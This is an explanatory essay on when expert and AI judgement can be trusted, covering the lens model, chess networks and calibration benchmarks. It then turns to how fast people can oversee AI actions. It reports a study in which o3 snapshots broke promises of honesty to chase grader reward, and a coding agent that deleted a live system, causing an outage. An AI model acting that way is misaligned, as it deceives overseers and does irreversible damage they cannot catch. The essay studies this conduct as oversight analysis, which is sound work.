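Long before Kahneman and Klein wrote about validity, psychologists could measure it with Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, which treats a judgement and the truth as two separate functions of the same cues. Suppose an analyst scores each of 100 alerts from 0 to 100 for how much damage she expects, and investigators later establish how much damage each incident did. The cues are facts about each alert, such as the number of failed logins and the amount of data leaving the network.

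A researcher then fits two formulas, each of which multiplies the cues by weights and adds them up. One formula predicts the actual damage as well as possible, and the other predicts the analyst's scores. The *lens model equation*, which Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, relates her accuracy to these formulas:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term except the square roots is a correlation, for which 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

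- *r*, achievement, is the correlation between her scores and the actual damage.
- *Rₑ*, environmental predictability, is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the actual damage.
- *Rₛ*, consistency, is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and her scores. It falls if she treats similar alerts differently from one day to the next.
- *G*, matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
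- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas fail to explain. It is above 0 if she makes good use of something the formulas leave out.

The equation comes from splitting the damage and her scores into two parts each. If both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the damage consists of a predictable part with standard deviation Rₑ and a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − Rₑ²). Her scores split in the same way, with Rₛ in place of Rₑ. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so r has only two terms, one from the product of the predictable parts and one from the product of the remainders.

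Suppose the analyst weights the cues well (G = 0.9), is fairly consistent (Rₛ = 0.8) and uses nothing outside the formulas (C = 0). Her achievement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65 in a predictable environment (Rₑ = 0.9), but 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.22 in a less predictable one (Rₑ = 0.3).

These correlations are easier to interpret as the chance that she ranks two alerts in the right order. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If scores and damage both follow a bell curve, a correlation of r gives a chance of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

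| Who or what judges | r if Rₑ = 0.9 | Pairs in right order | r if Rₑ = 0.3 | Pairs in right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 0.65 | 72% | 0.22 | 57% |
| Her own weights, applied with perfect consistency | 0.81 | 80% | 0.27 | 59% |
| The best weights, applied with perfect consistency | 0.90 | 86% | 0.30 | 60% |

The analyst is equally skilled in both environments, but she does little better than chance in the second. More training would hardly help her there, since even the best formula gets only 60% of the pairs right.

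Rushing does the most harm in the predictable environment, where her judgement is most useful. If it lowers her consistency from 0.8 to 0.5, her achievement falls from 0.65 to 0.41 there, but only from 0.22 to 0.14 in the other environment.

The table's second row represents *bootstrapping*, in which a formula fitted to a person's past judgements replaces the person. Lewis Goldberg tested this with 29 clinicians, who used personality test scores from 861 patients to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The formula fitted to a clinician's judgements applied the same rule to every patient, and on new cases it was almost always more accurate than that clinician.

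A low Rₑ does not prove that an environment has low validity in Kahneman and Klein's sense, because Rₑ depends on which cues the researcher thought to include. Suppose Rₑ is 0.3 but the analyst also uses some local knowledge, so that C is 0.5. The second half of the equation adds 0.29, and her achievement rises from 0.22 to 0.50. The neonatal nurses had such knowledge, and so did the university analysts who knew that students set up encrypted tunnels. A company that measured predictability from its logs alone could wrongly conclude that nobody can judge these alerts, even though its own staff were judging them every day.

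### What the lens studies found

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 task environments in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. Average achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80, predictability at 0.79 and C at 0.05. Bootstrapping would have raised average achievement to 0.64. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches similar general conclusions.

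Some of the results fit poorly with the idea that skill needs a valid environment. Across all the studies, people matched the cues about as well, and were about as consistent, in noisy environments as in predictable ones. But most of the studies used laboratory tasks, often with only two or three cues. In the field studies, judges were more consistent when the environment was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52. The table also shows that good matching and consistency achieve little when predictability is low.

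Experts were no more accurate than novices. Their tasks were somewhat less predictable, and they relied more on information outside the formulas, with C averaging 0.17 against 0.03 for novices. After Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for both differences, experts were more consistent than novices but still no more accurate. This is a reason not to accept a job title as evidence of skill. It is weaker evidence against the skill of the fire commanders and nurses, which may depend on combinations of cues that a weighted sum can't capture.

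A more serious difficulty is that Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcomes helped them learn, even though achievement rose by an average of 0.18 between the first and last blocks in studies with repeated trials. People learned more when researchers told them how the cues were related to the outcome.

Kahneman and Klein's third condition may still hold despite this, because people in these studies had only about 100 trials on average, while fire commanders learn over decades. Commanders also get richer feedback than a bare result. At the plastics factory, the colour of the smoke helped the commander locate the fire. Still, a company that wants better reviewers should probably explain which signs had distinguished the intruders, as well as telling reviewers which of their calls were wrong.

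The averages warrant some caution. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argue that earlier reviews did not properly correct for flaws such as measurement error, which can distort comparisons between kinds of task. Karelaia and Hogarth also had mostly group averages, so they could not examine how much individual judges differed.

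### What stayed in dispute

Kahneman and Klein subtitled their joint paper "A Failure to Disagree". Kahneman later said that they "did not really agree", because he remained a critic of expert intuition and Klein an admirer. In *Conversations With Kahneman*, Klein calls the subtitle somewhat misleading and writes that "we disagreed all the time". Both still accepted the paper's conditions for trusting intuitive judgement.

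Kahneman and Klein both thought that most everyday intuitive judgements are sound, but they had different hunches about how common the exceptions are. In a joint interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Kahneman said that he trusted intuition less than Klein did when a problem was unique or nearly so. Klein thought that most business decisions, though far from highly predictable, have enough structure to make an executive's intuition worth considering.

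Kahneman and Klein agreed that formulas beat people in two kinds of environment. Where cues predict outcomes very weakly, a formula can detect them and use them consistently. Where cues predict outcomes very well, people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. They also agreed that a good formula needs a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. They still wanted people to supervise it, although they knew that supervisors tend to become less watchful. They disagreed about how to interpret an organisation's resistance to a formula. Kahneman usually saw it as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the formula.

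Klein and Kahneman disagreed about when checklists help. Klein approved of pilots using them before take-off, but doubted that they help in ambiguous situations, where it takes expertise to decide whether an item applies. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in ambiguous situations, because a checklist can restrain overconfidence even if it can't prevent errors. They may have had different kinds of checklist in mind. Kahneman's examples were questions about the process, such as whether several reports all came from one source, which a person can answer without resolving the ambiguity.

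Klein and Kahneman also disagreed about "bias". Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, complains that researchers on heuristics and biases mostly study people without experience, try to debunk experts instead of learning from them, and count errors without duly crediting insights. He thinks trying too hard to prevent errors can make performance worse. Kahneman advised postponing intuition for as long as possible, so that an early impression doesn't colour everything that follows.

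Klein and Kahneman almost swapped sides on time pressure. Klein told McKinsey that people should never simply act on a gut feeling, but should treat it as information to evaluate deliberately. Kahneman replied that people under time pressure have to follow their intuition. He was surely right that they often have no alternative, but that doesn't make the intuition more accurate. A trader with three seconds to decide has to rely on a hunch about a share price, even though the hunch is worthless.

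### Fast and frugal rules

A third school, led by the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, thinks more highly of shortcuts than Kahneman does and explains intuition differently from Klein. According to Scientific American's *Can We Rely on Our Intuition?*, Gigerenzer regards intuition as a form of unconscious intelligence, often based on simple rules that ignore most of the information. For instance, someone who needs running shoes can skip the research and buy the pair that an experienced runner wears.

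The school calls such rules *fast-and-frugal heuristics*. One of them, *take-the-best*, compares two options on the most informative cue and chooses the one that does better. It moves on to the next cue only if the options tie. Suppose the correct weights for three yes-or-no cues are 4, 2 and 1. An option that wins on the first cue leads by 4 points, and the other two cues can reduce that lead by at most 3. So take-the-best makes the same choice as adding up all the weighted cues, with less work. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the two minor cues can together outweigh the first, and the rule will sometimes choose wrongly.

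Klein holds that intuition draws on thousands of specific patterns that take years to acquire. Gigerenzer's rules are general, and a novice can use them if they suit the structure of the environment. But the novice also has to know which cue to consider first. Karelaia and Hogarth found that average achievement was lowest, at 0.51, in environments where each cue outweighed all the lesser ones together, and highest, at 0.66, where all cues deserved equal weight. They concluded that people need some expertise to use rules that depend on one or a few cues.

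Klein describes an experiment in which Garcia-Retamero and Dhami asked experienced burglars and experienced police officers to judge which houses were attractive targets for burglary. Both groups used take-the-best, while novices added up the cues. But the burglars looked first for an alarm, and the police for easy access through ground-floor doors and windows. Anyone who examined only how the two groups reasoned would have rated them equally expert, although they had learned different things about burglary.

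### From a good record to a single decision

These conditions can be hard to check. Kahneman and Klein inferred that long-term political forecasting is impossible partly because experts had failed at it for so long. But if experts' failure is the evidence that an environment has no validity, that lack of validity can't then be the reason to distrust their next forecast. Checking validity requires independent evidence, such as how well a formula or other people perform.

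Such evidence for short-range forecasts came after their paper. From 2011, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran forecasting tournaments on political and economic questions, most of which had an answer within a year. The most accurate volunteers in one year tended to stay ahead in the next, which luck alone would not produce. So political events are partly predictable over months, even if they aren't over decades. But the best forecasters mostly worked by research and frequent small revisions, so the tournaments give little reason to trust a snap judgement about politics.

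Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that skill will develop either. Kahneman and Klein write that people with enough talent will eventually develop it, but they also mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to a player's looks. In the first study that Kahneman published with Amos Tversky, experienced statisticians, including two textbook authors, chose sample sizes badly because they relied on intuition, even though they knew how to calculate the right answer.

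Even a skilled judge's record supports trust only in their decisions as a group. Suppose a nurse with an ideal training history is right 19 times out of 20. In 200 quick judgements she will make about ten mistakes, and her training record won't show which ten. The record can still justify acting on her word when waiting would be dangerous, but a blood test might show whether she is right about a particular baby. Likewise, a stock picker's lack of skill doesn't mean that his latest choice will lose money.

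The record also applies only if the new case resembles the old ones, and the expert can help judge whether it does. According to Kahneman and Klein, experts are often good at noticing that a situation is unusual, because they compare it with patterns they know. They are much worse at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. A supervisor with time for one question should therefore ask the nurse whether anything about this baby looks unfamiliar, rather than how sure she is.

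## Do AI systems meet the conditions for trustworthy intuition?

The questions about validity, practice and feedback that a hospital can ask about a nurse also apply to a model that answers immediately. A company may get more precise answers about its model, because the training data are on file, while nobody recorded everything the nurse has seen.

### Chess without search

Chess has about as much validity as an environment can have, because the position on the board, with a few facts about earlier moves, determines which moves are best. Chess programs have traditionally found good moves by search, a mechanical form of deliberation. They try a move, then the possible replies, then the replies to those, and compare the resulting positions. Many programs also use a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and researchers can turn off the search to see how well the network plays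 alone.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without explicitly searching through future moves. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, 50 milliseconds to estimate the winning chances after each legal move. The network learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates, which took the equivalent of about 24 years of continuous computation. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

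The network had to generalise, because nearly every game soon reaches positions not in the training data. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training. In blitz games on Lichess, it was rated 2,895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. One possible reason for the gap is that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Another is that people resign hopeless positions that the network might have failed to win.

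Scoring every legal move takes 20 to 30 forward passes per turn. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that picks its move in one pass, with less than a fiftieth of the computation. In a tournament among programs, it rated 2,374, slightly above the earlier network's 2,299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cautions that this figure is comparable only with those of other programs. In a short match reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a network from the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, using one pass per move, won all five games against a person rated above 2,100. Few people could do that, but it falls well short of proving the grandmaster strength claimed in the paper's title.

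Deliberation still adds a great deal. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, a Leela network rated 2,292 without search and 2,858 with 400 steps of search per move. The standard rating formula gives a player rated *d* points higher an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so the version with search would score about 96% against the one without. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) found a larger gap in a program built on a small computing budget, which rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with up to five seconds of search. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. As with the grandmasters playing blitz, an expert's fast answer can be very good and still clearly worse than their slow one.

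None of this would help where no cue predicts the outcome. If engineers trained a network on coin flips, it would return "heads" or "tails" as quickly as a chess network returns a move. A network trained on share prices might find faint patterns that people miss, as simple formulas sometimes do, but only if those patterns exist.

A trained model can at least provide independent evidence of whether an environment is valid. If a network predicts fresh cases better than chance, the data must contain some usable information, even if nobody can say what it is. But the fresh cases have to come from the place where the network will be used. Researchers found that one pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. If some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, knowing the hospital helps predict the disease in the pooled data, but it can't help distinguish between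 two patients in the same ward.

### What the feedback teaches

The chess networks also had excellent feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on grades for every legal move in about 530 million positions. Leela's networks learn from search as well. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a searching program plays games against itself, and the network learns to predict how often the search visited each move and who won. In both cases a program did the deliberation in advance by searching, and the network learned to produce the conclusions without searching.

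A small flaw in such feedback can still teach a system odd behavior. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded the winning chance as 100%, whether the mate would take three moves or five, so their network did not learn to prefer the quicker win. In overwhelmingly won positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans, and occasionally it drew or lost. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five looked certain to win. They could do this because they had noticed the problem and already had a program that could find the right move.

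Other feedback is wicked in Hogarth's sense because it consistently rewards the wrong lesson. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right. Every training score was consistent with going for the coin, so more of the same training would only have made the agent better at running right.

The network-defence agent is more likely to have this problem than the chess networks, because there is no equivalent of Stockfish to label break-ins. Its training labels come from investigations, and investigators mostly look into computers that somebody already suspects. If an intruder goes unnoticed, the training data labels the computer harmless, and the agent is rewarded for ignoring it. An analyst who never hears about the intruders she missed has the same problem, but she learns from a few thousand alerts, while the agent might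 learn from millions. The extra cases reduce random error, but if all the labels share a mistake, they make the agent reproduce it more faithfully.

### Uneven skill

Kahneman and Klein considered fractionated expertise normal in people, and AI models have it too, in a less familiar form. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers kept only originals that at least three of four people solved and that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail at easy questions in general.

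On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which a model passes only if it answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. They estimated the pass rate from six runs per question, by calculating the chance that four runs chosen at random from the six are all correct. One wrong answer in the six lowers that chance from 1 to a third. The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strict test, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

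This result is better than it may seem. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because they tend to get the same questions wrong repeatedly, and testing can in principle find failures of this kind.

It is hard to know what to test. When one of the 12 best models failed on any question in a family of four, it most often failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question and little trouble with the rest. A person would have thought the four questions much alike, so a good record on similar-looking cases doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be correct.

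People's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to where models fail. The models almost always got logical deduction right, though the human testers did worst at it, and did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A supervisor who concentrates on the cases that look hard to her may therefore overlook the ones the models get wrong.

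The study does not show that people are more reliable. The testers got 90.8% of the final original questions right, a lower score than the leading models achieved. The researchers attributed all the testers' errors to carelessness or misjudgement rather than to faulty questions. Each person answered each question only once, so nobody knows how a person would do on 16 answers in a row to the same question.

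The results most relevant to fast decisions come from models that had little or no time to think. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, passed the strict test on 44.7% of families when it could reason at length and on 8.0% when it had to answer without thinking. A small amount of thinking recovered most of the difference. The newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6%, but 18 to 20 points less at a setting where it reported no thinking. Both models still wrote their answers over many forward passes, so these figures may overstate how well a system limited to one pass would do.

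How much thinking helps depends on the task. When researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking from high to low, the Google model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Requiring quick answers may therefore reduce accuracy a lot on calculations but only a little on questions about pictures, where the model isn't very dependable even with high thinking.

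AI performance on professional work is similarly uneven. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing code to run and serve models. These agents work for long stretches, so the figures don't measure snap judgements, but they do show that a manager could learn little about how well an agent does either job from its general reputation for being good at AI research.

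### Confidence in a machine

Kahneman and Klein warn against using an expert's confidence as a sign of accuracy. Researchers can test directly whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy by asking it for a probability with each answer. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

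*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than random guessing with honestly stated probabilities. Two models did better than the person who took the same test. Models that spent more effort on reasoning were generally better calibrated, which suggests that models that answer at once may be less well calibrated.

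Models can be badly overconfident on problems at the edge of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a leading model 87 open problems in mathematics. Its average estimated chance of solving each problem was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093.

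The same probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking problems. Given one problem that the model solved and one that it didn't, it had assigned the higher probability to the solved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This estimate is rough because the model solved only nine problems, but it suggests that someone choosing which problems to give the model could have used the order of its probabilities while ignoring their exact values.

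The warning about human confidence therefore also applies to a single answer from a model taken at face value, but a model's confidence is easier to correct. If the network-defence agent assigns a 90% probability of intrusion to each of 1,000 alerts, and investigators find intruders in 600 of them, the company can treat "90%" as 60% from then on. It could correct an analyst's confidence in the same way, but she would take years to make 1,000 such judgements, and her habits might change in the meantime. The correction depends on investigators finding the intruders, and it no longer holds if the attackers change their methods or the company changes the model.

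Another safeguard for experts is that they often notice when a case is unusual. Some of the errors that Kelly and colleagues collected suggest that models are weaker at this. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the usual version of a famous puzzle, overlooking a detail the researchers had changed. Most wrong answers also showed no visible doubt. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody labelled the correct answers for hedging, so hedging can't yet be treated as a warning sign.

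### What testing can add

Kahneman and Klein asked about training because they usually had no direct measure of an expert's accuracy. Klein's team, for example, had 156 decisions from 26 fire officers and could not rerun any of them. AI models can often be tested directly. Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times and in slightly altered forms, collecting 58,752 answers in all. A company could run the network-defence agent through millions of recorded alerts before connecting it to anything. Where such tests are possible and resemble the real work, they are better evidence than any account of how the model learned.

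However, test results go out of date sooner for a model than for an officer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed the strict test on 49.7% of families and Fable 5.2 on 73.7%, so one version's results are a poor guide to the next version's, even when the next is better. Google withdrew a model that Kelly and colleagues had used to develop their questions and routed requests for it to its successor. A customer who had tested the old model would then have been relying on one she had never tested. Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. If a fire officer misreads a particular kind of smoke, the officer at the next station may read it correctly, but a thousand computers running the same defence agent will all misread the same things.

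### Skill and aims

The conditions for trusting intuition concern skill. Kahneman and Klein had little reason to ask about aims, since a fire commander wants to put the fire out and a nurse wants the baby to live. A trained model's aims are uncertain, and wicked feedback can produce the wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two look identical, so even a perfect record on a million tests wouldn't show which one the model had learned.

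Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its developers or its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then did a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The copy that believes the leadership wants the task finished should break the promise more often than the other copy if the model follows its developers, and less often if it follows the grader.

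The researchers planted these beliefs through training because a model that read them in its instructions might disbelieve them or suspect a test. They set the two authorities against each other because describing only one gave confusing results. For example, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must favour it too. To check the final method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks.

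They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by nearly 70 in the late one. Later snapshots also followed the grader more on neutral matters of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Their preferences between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

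These results come from one training run and mostly from programming tasks, and the released o3 did have safety training. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured one side. Still, the experiment compares two copies that differ only in what they learned about the authorities. That provides much stronger evidence about aims than anyone could get from a nurse or a fire officer.

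The o3 snapshots reasoned in writing, and the text often made the choice between honesty and reward explicit. A model that answers in one forward pass would break the promise without producing any such text. It could also be excellent at recognising its situation, since it has to recognise what the grader will reward before it can act on it. In that case, the more frequent practice and faster feedback that make a nurse's hunches more trustworthy would make the model better at earning reward for behaviour its overseers never wanted.

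## Can a person judge an AI action while it happens?

A company that can't be sure of its agent's skill or aims may still hope that somebody watching it can step in when it goes wrong. She would have to notice that something is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the harm becomes irreversible:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(irreversible)

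How soon the damage becomes permanent often matters more than how fast the agent acts. Suppose the network-defence agent wrongly isolates a computer in the accounts department that has an hour left to send salaries to the bank, and only missing that deadline would cause serious harm. An analyst notices the isolation after two minutes, takes the usual 11.5 minutes to investigate and decide, and needs one more minute to reconnect the computer. She finishes 14.5 minutes after the mistake, about 45 minutes before the deadline.

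Now suppose the company also lets the agent delete files that look like malicious software, and it deletes the only copy of the salary records. The harm is permanent after 300 milliseconds, so hiring a faster analyst wouldn't help. If the agent instead moved suspicious files to a locked folder and erased them a day later, the same analyst would have plenty of time to catch the mistake.

Isolation isn't always reversible either. Cutting off a computer that controls a chemical reactor could do lasting damage within a minute, even though the agent uses the same command to isolate an office computer. The company has to know what each computer is for before it can work out how long a reviewer has.

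It also has to allow for slow checks. In the university's operations centre, a quarter of cases took longer than about 28 minutes. If the salary deadline were 20 minutes away, the typical check would finish in time, but between a quarter and half of checks would not.

### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured these times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until a person has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, almost all in simulators, in which drivers took back control after a warning or a hazard. A driver has to perceive the signal, understand it, choose a response, move hands and feet back to the controls, and brake or steer. This took 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

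Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over if they were holding a phone or another device, and one second less on their second takeover. They also took longer when they were given more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry, so a slow response doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have responded sooner.

Most drivers respond fairly quickly to a request to take control, but a few take much longer, so a car that allows only the average time will leave some people with too little time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, proposes that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The paper advises against a very long buffer, because drivers may become less alert or treat an early request as a false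 alarm.

The danger may continue to grow after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 take-overs on real roads, in cars whose drivers must supervise the automation throughout. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, on average.

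This means that the time to act should include the time the action needs to take effect. It doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because a gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have slowed the car enough, and nobody knows what the automation would have done.

Drivers also have an easier job than the analyst. They can see the hazard through the windscreen, they have usually driven for years, and braking is often the right response. In most of the experiments, the car also signalled when to take over. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this handover in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and distinguish it from error detection, in which a person has to find the fault herself. The defence agent gives no warning before it isolates the wrong computer, so its overseer has to detect the error, and 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to how long that takes.

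### Five cases an hour

At 11.5 minutes per case, an analyst can check about five cases an hour. If alerts come in at random, she will sometimes have none and sometimes several at once, and each new alert has to wait until she has finished the earlier ones. Suppose λ alerts arrive per hour on average and she can handle μ per hour. A standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on an alert:

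Average wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours, if λ is less than μ

The formula assumes that most checks are short and a few are very long, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. With an average check of 11.5 minutes, μ is 5.2, and one analyst would get these results in the long run:

| Alerts per hour | Average wait before the check | Checks not finished within an hour of the alert |
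|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 minutes | 4% |
| 4 | 38 minutes | 30% |
| 5 | 4.4 hours | 80% |

The analyst works equally fast in every row. At four alerts an hour, she is busy only 77% of the time, but 30% of her checks would miss a one-hour deadline. She has to be idle fairly often to intervene in time, even though a manager might see that idle time as slack.

### Approval in seconds

A reviewer who falls behind can catch up by checking less. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 interviewed six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the system's markings were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts verify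 each target independently.

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each case could get through 180 an hour and read about 79 words on each. That may be enough to check a target's sex, but it is far too little to establish whether the target is a militant.

In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, also accepted most of the agent's requests for permission (93%). That rate alone doesn't show that they weren't paying attention, because careful reviewers would have accepted the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. To find out how carefully people check, a company would have to plant some harmful requests and count how many users accept.

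Many users stop reviewing individual requests. In another analysis, Anthropic found that new users let the agent proceed without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is sensible as long as the trouble can be undone.

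Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They write that as agents prove useful, people review their work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. They also describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, chose to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, not the agent. On either account, nobody noticed the deletion until it was too late to stop it.

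### Why people accept wrong answers

Even with enough time, people check a machine less carefully when it is usually right. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simplified flying tasks on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker.

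Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

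On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underestimated its reliability and still failed to check it, so excessive faith in the aid can't fully explain the failure, and warning people that a machine makes mistakes may do little good.

In this work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid improved their overall performance but made them worse at catching its mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported on the work and argued that it should cause alarm about cockpit design. An airline might still reasonably accept more missed mistakes in exchange for better overall performance, but that is a bad trade-off for an overseer whose whole job is to catch the mistakes.

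Professionals have more practice than these students, but they aren't immune to automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interface design can contribute to the bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

Explanations from the AI system don't reliably solve the problem either. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that explanations often made people more willing to accept an AI system without making their decisions more accurate. Putting more effort into verification made people less complacent, but a reviewer with 20 seconds per case has no time to do that.

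### Two shootdowns by Patriot, and one by the Vincennes

The US Army has supervised a fast automated weapon, the Patriot air-defence system, since the 1980s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three airmen died, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

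In the first case, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Commanders then tried to give themselves time for a second look. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

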